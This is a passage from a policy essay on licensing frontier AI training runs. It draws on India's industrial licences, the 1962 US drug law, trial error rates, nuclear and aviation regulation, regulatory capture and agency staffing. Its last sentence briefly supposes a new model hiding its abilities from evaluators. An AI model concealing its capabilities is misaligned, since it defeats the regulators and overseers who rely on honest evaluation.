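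Frontier developers would have a lot to gain from objecting to a rival's training run. If they stood to lose $6bn to the hypothetical run, opposition that raised the chance of refusal from 16% to 57% would be worth about $2.5bn to them. An AI licensing law could ask rivals for technical evidence without letting them force a hearing. Six of the 38 states in the review go further and bar outside objections altogether.

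Hospitals are a poor comparison for AI when it comes to who pays, because insured patients have little reason to ask whether a scanner was worth buying, while investors do have reason to ask whether a training run is worth funding. The comparison works better for duplicated spending, since hospitals, like AI developers, take business from each other. The hospital studies can't be used to judge whether officials would recognise a dangerous model, because a new hospital wing doesn't carry a risk of mass deaths.

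### India's industrial licences

From 1951 an Indian company needed a government licence to open, substantially expand or move a factory, or to start a new product line. Under this system, which became known as the Licence Raj, officials used licences to make companies' output fit the national plan. The government exempted about a third of industries from licensing in 1985 and most of the rest in 1991.

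Aghion, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, compared industries that no longer needed licences with those that still did, using data from 16 Indian states between 1980 and 1997. Removing the licensing requirement led to about 6% more factories, so the requirement had been keeping companies out. The estimated effect on output was an average rise of about 3%, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 5% to a rise of 12%.

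The effect varied widely between states. Output in delicensed industries rose in nine states and fell in seven, compared with industries still under licence. Delicensed industries grew faster where labour law favoured employers, so removing licensing helped most where other restrictions were light.

Indian companies also spent time and money competing for licences and other privileges instead of making things, which the output figures don't include. The economist Anne Krueger estimated in 1974 that import licences and other controls had created privileges worth 7.3% of India's national income in 1964.

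India's License Raj covered most of organised manufacturing, whereas frontier AI licensing would cover a handful of companies. AI licensing would resemble the Indian system only if officials decided how many models the country needed and who should make them. When India abolished most licences in 1991, it kept them for some industries, partly for security and safety. But the system had lasted 40 years, and removing it took two unexpectedly reformist governments and a balance-of-payments crisis. Anyone who supports an AI licence as a temporary measure should therefore want the law to expire unless Congress renews it.

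### What the 1962 drug law did

Before 1962 the FDA could keep a drug off the market if the company hadn't shown it to be safe, but the agency had to decide within 180 days. The 1962 law also required proof that drugs worked, gave the FDA control over how companies tested them, and removed the deadline.

Peltzman found that the number of drugs introduced with a new active ingredient fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To check whether the 1962 change in the law was responsible, he built a statistical model from earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed. A comparison with Britain also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain, but in 1966–71 it introduced about half as many.

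He then compared the law's benefits and costs. The law saved patients between $56m and $139m a year by keeping ineffective drugs off the market. But it cost them $300m to $400m by keeping out effective ones, and weaker competition cost another $50m. Peltzman concluded that the law was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on everything Americans spent on medicines.

His most damaging claim was that the FDA had not been selective. He thought the results would have been much the same if Congress had simply set a quota on new drugs. If he was right, the FDA was like the body in the earlier comparison that can't tell good proposals from bad ones.

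His own data are more favorable to the FDA. Using reviews by the American Medical Association, he classed a drug as doubtful if there was some reason to think it didn't work or was no better than a cheaper one. Of the reviewed drugs, 16 of the 80 from 1960–62 were doubtful (20%), compared with nine of the 94 from 1964–70 (about 10%). He gave this little weight because chance could have produced such a difference about 7% of the time, and because the money wasted had not fallen relative to the benefits of new drugs. But if we take the shares at face value and assume that 41 drugs a year would have been introduced without the law, the law stopped about 80% of the doubtful drugs and 55% of the good ones. In the AI example, a licensing body with those error rates would do better than funding everything if more than about 17% of runs were dangerous.

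Companies probably never submitted many of the missing drugs for approval. Developing a drug cost $24m in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute. Companies dropped drugs that could no longer earn back that cost. An AI authority that wanted to know how many good training runs it was preventing would likewise have to count the ones nobody proposed.

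Peltzman left drug safety out of his calculation, which limits how far it applies to AI. The public supported the 1962 law mainly because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. But the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old safety rule. His results are therefore evidence against having officials judge whether a product is useful, but provide little evidence about having them judge whether it is safe.

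### How many mistakes of each kind to accept

Statisticians who design a drug trial can choose how often they will be wrong. They compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and the FDA approves the drug if the difference exceeds a cut-off. A lower cut-off lets through more drugs that work and more that don't. By convention, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one about an 80% chance. Statisticians borrowed these numbers from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where a wrong rejection means throwing away a good part.

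In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated a cut-off instead of using the conventional one. They estimated the harm from each mistake, using data on how much suffering and death each disease causes, and looked for the cut-off and trial size with the lowest expected harm. In the 2015 working paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for 25 of the diseases that kill the most Americans.

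| Disease | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |
| Usual standard for every disease | 2.5% |

The usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, because patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. It is slightly too lax for prostate cancer, which is often less deadly. So a critic who calls the FDA too cautious in general is wrong about some diseases. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine new results with earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the first approach the draft proposes is still to design trials around the rate of false approvals.

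The same logic applies to AI. An official should approve the hypothetical run if its chance of being dangerous is below 20%. If the worst outcome were a $100tn catastrophe instead of a $10tn one, the chance would have to be below 2%. A single standard for every frontier model would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. But officials can't choose their error rates as precisely as the FDA can, because they have no equivalent of a trial with hundreds of patients in each group, and nobody has measured how reliable their evidence is.

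### Did licensing make nuclear power and flying safer?

In his Common Dreams essay, Sachs wrote that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them, but he cited no evidence.

American nuclear power is safe. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor in the United States. The Soviet Union had no regulator independent enough to challenge the design of the Chernobyl reactor, which lacked the strong containment building that American regulators required. The reactor exploded in 1986, killing about 30 people within months and exposing millions to radiation.

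Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus calculated in 2016 that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and finished after it, typically cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Regulators changed the requirements while the plants were half built, so companies had to tear out finished work. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity also hurt the industry. South Korea licenses reactors too, but its costs fell over several decades as it built the same designs repeatedly. Licensing may therefore be less expensive than changing the rules during construction.

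The high cost of reactors also made deaths from other power sources more likely. By one widely used estimate, coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power fewer than one. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if strict rules lead a country to build a coal plant instead, about 200 more people die each year. Licensing therefore probably made reactors safer but electricity as a whole more dangerous.

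Aviation is a better example for Sachs. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts explain part of the improvement, and airlines would have wanted safe aircraft even without licensing, so nobody can say how much of it is due to licensing.

Until 1978, American airlines needed two sorts of licence, a safety certificate and permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly each interstate route. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled interstate services, and it granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the board did not regulate, charged about half as much as interstate airlines for similar distances. Congress abolished the route licences in 1978 but kept the safety certificates.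 Fares fell, and flying continued to get safer.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having a few huge projects and a small chance of disaster. It is less like aviation, where investigators learn from accidents and near misses among tens of millions of flights a year. AI officials would start with dozens of runs to learn from, and they would be changing their rules during projects because methods change quickly. A developer could at least ask that the rules in force at the start of a run apply until it ends, unless tests reveal a new danger.

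### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up controlling their regulators. A company with billions at stake follows every decision, while each member of the public loses too little to do the same. The Civil Aeronautics Board fits this theory well. The hospital and drug laws fit it less well, because hospitals under certificates of need don't seem to earn more, and Peltzman found it hard to explain the 1962 drug law as a disguised cartel.

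In AI, capture could increase both sorts of mistake. Established developers might persuade officials to refuse newcomers, or to approve their own dangerous runs. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators also criticised the FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. PharmTech's *FDA interactions with industry under scrutiny* reports that FDA staff helped the manufacturer revise its trials, then approved the drug despite doubtful evidence and internal objections.

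Regulators of a new technology have to deal with the companies building it, because they know the most about it. But regulators can publish records of these meetings and leave the final decision to staff who didn't advise the developer. Congress can also give the jobs of promoting and licensing a technology to separate agencies, as it did with nuclear power in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. Japan kept both jobs in one ministry, and a parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers over AI to the commerce secretary, whose department exists largely to promote American business.

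### Favouritism

A politician can also use licences to reward friends and punish critics. Developers expect up to $2bn in profit from the hypothetical run, so they would pay up to that much for permission to start it. Sachs, who wants licensing, says no administration should be able to use it to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to AI models.

The usual remedy is to give the decision to several officials with fixed terms, require them to explain it in writing and let the applicant appeal to a court. Such rules would have made it easier to tell whether politics influenced the June 2026 restrictions. They also slow decisions down, and they can't correct a prejudice the officials share. The Civil Aeronautics Board had several members, held hearings and published its reasons, yet it turned away every newcomer for a quarter of a century.

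### Lack of expert staff

The example assumes that officials can recognise 70% of dangerous runs. To do that, the licensing body would need staff who understand frontier training, and most people who do earn far more at the developers. Even a well-established agency can lose its experts. The statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives says that the FDA is hiring thousands of people to fill critical gaps, and that damage to its reputation is making hiring harder.

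Fees could pay for better staff. Drug companies have paid for part of the FDA's reviews since 1992, and reviews have become much faster. Massachusetts charges 0.2% of a project's value for a certificate of need. The same rate on the hypothetical $10bn run would raise $20m, twice what Congress set aside for the federal AI testing centre in fiscal 2026. Connecticut can hire an outside specialist for a difficult application and bill the applicant.

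An agency funded by licensing fees may become reluctant to refuse the companies that pay them. Congress could reduce that risk by charging the same fee whatever the decision and setting the agency's budget separately. Paying experts well also wouldn't give the agency knowledge that nobody has. They could spot a careless security plan or a badly designed test, but might do little better than chance at judging whether a new model was hiding its abilities.
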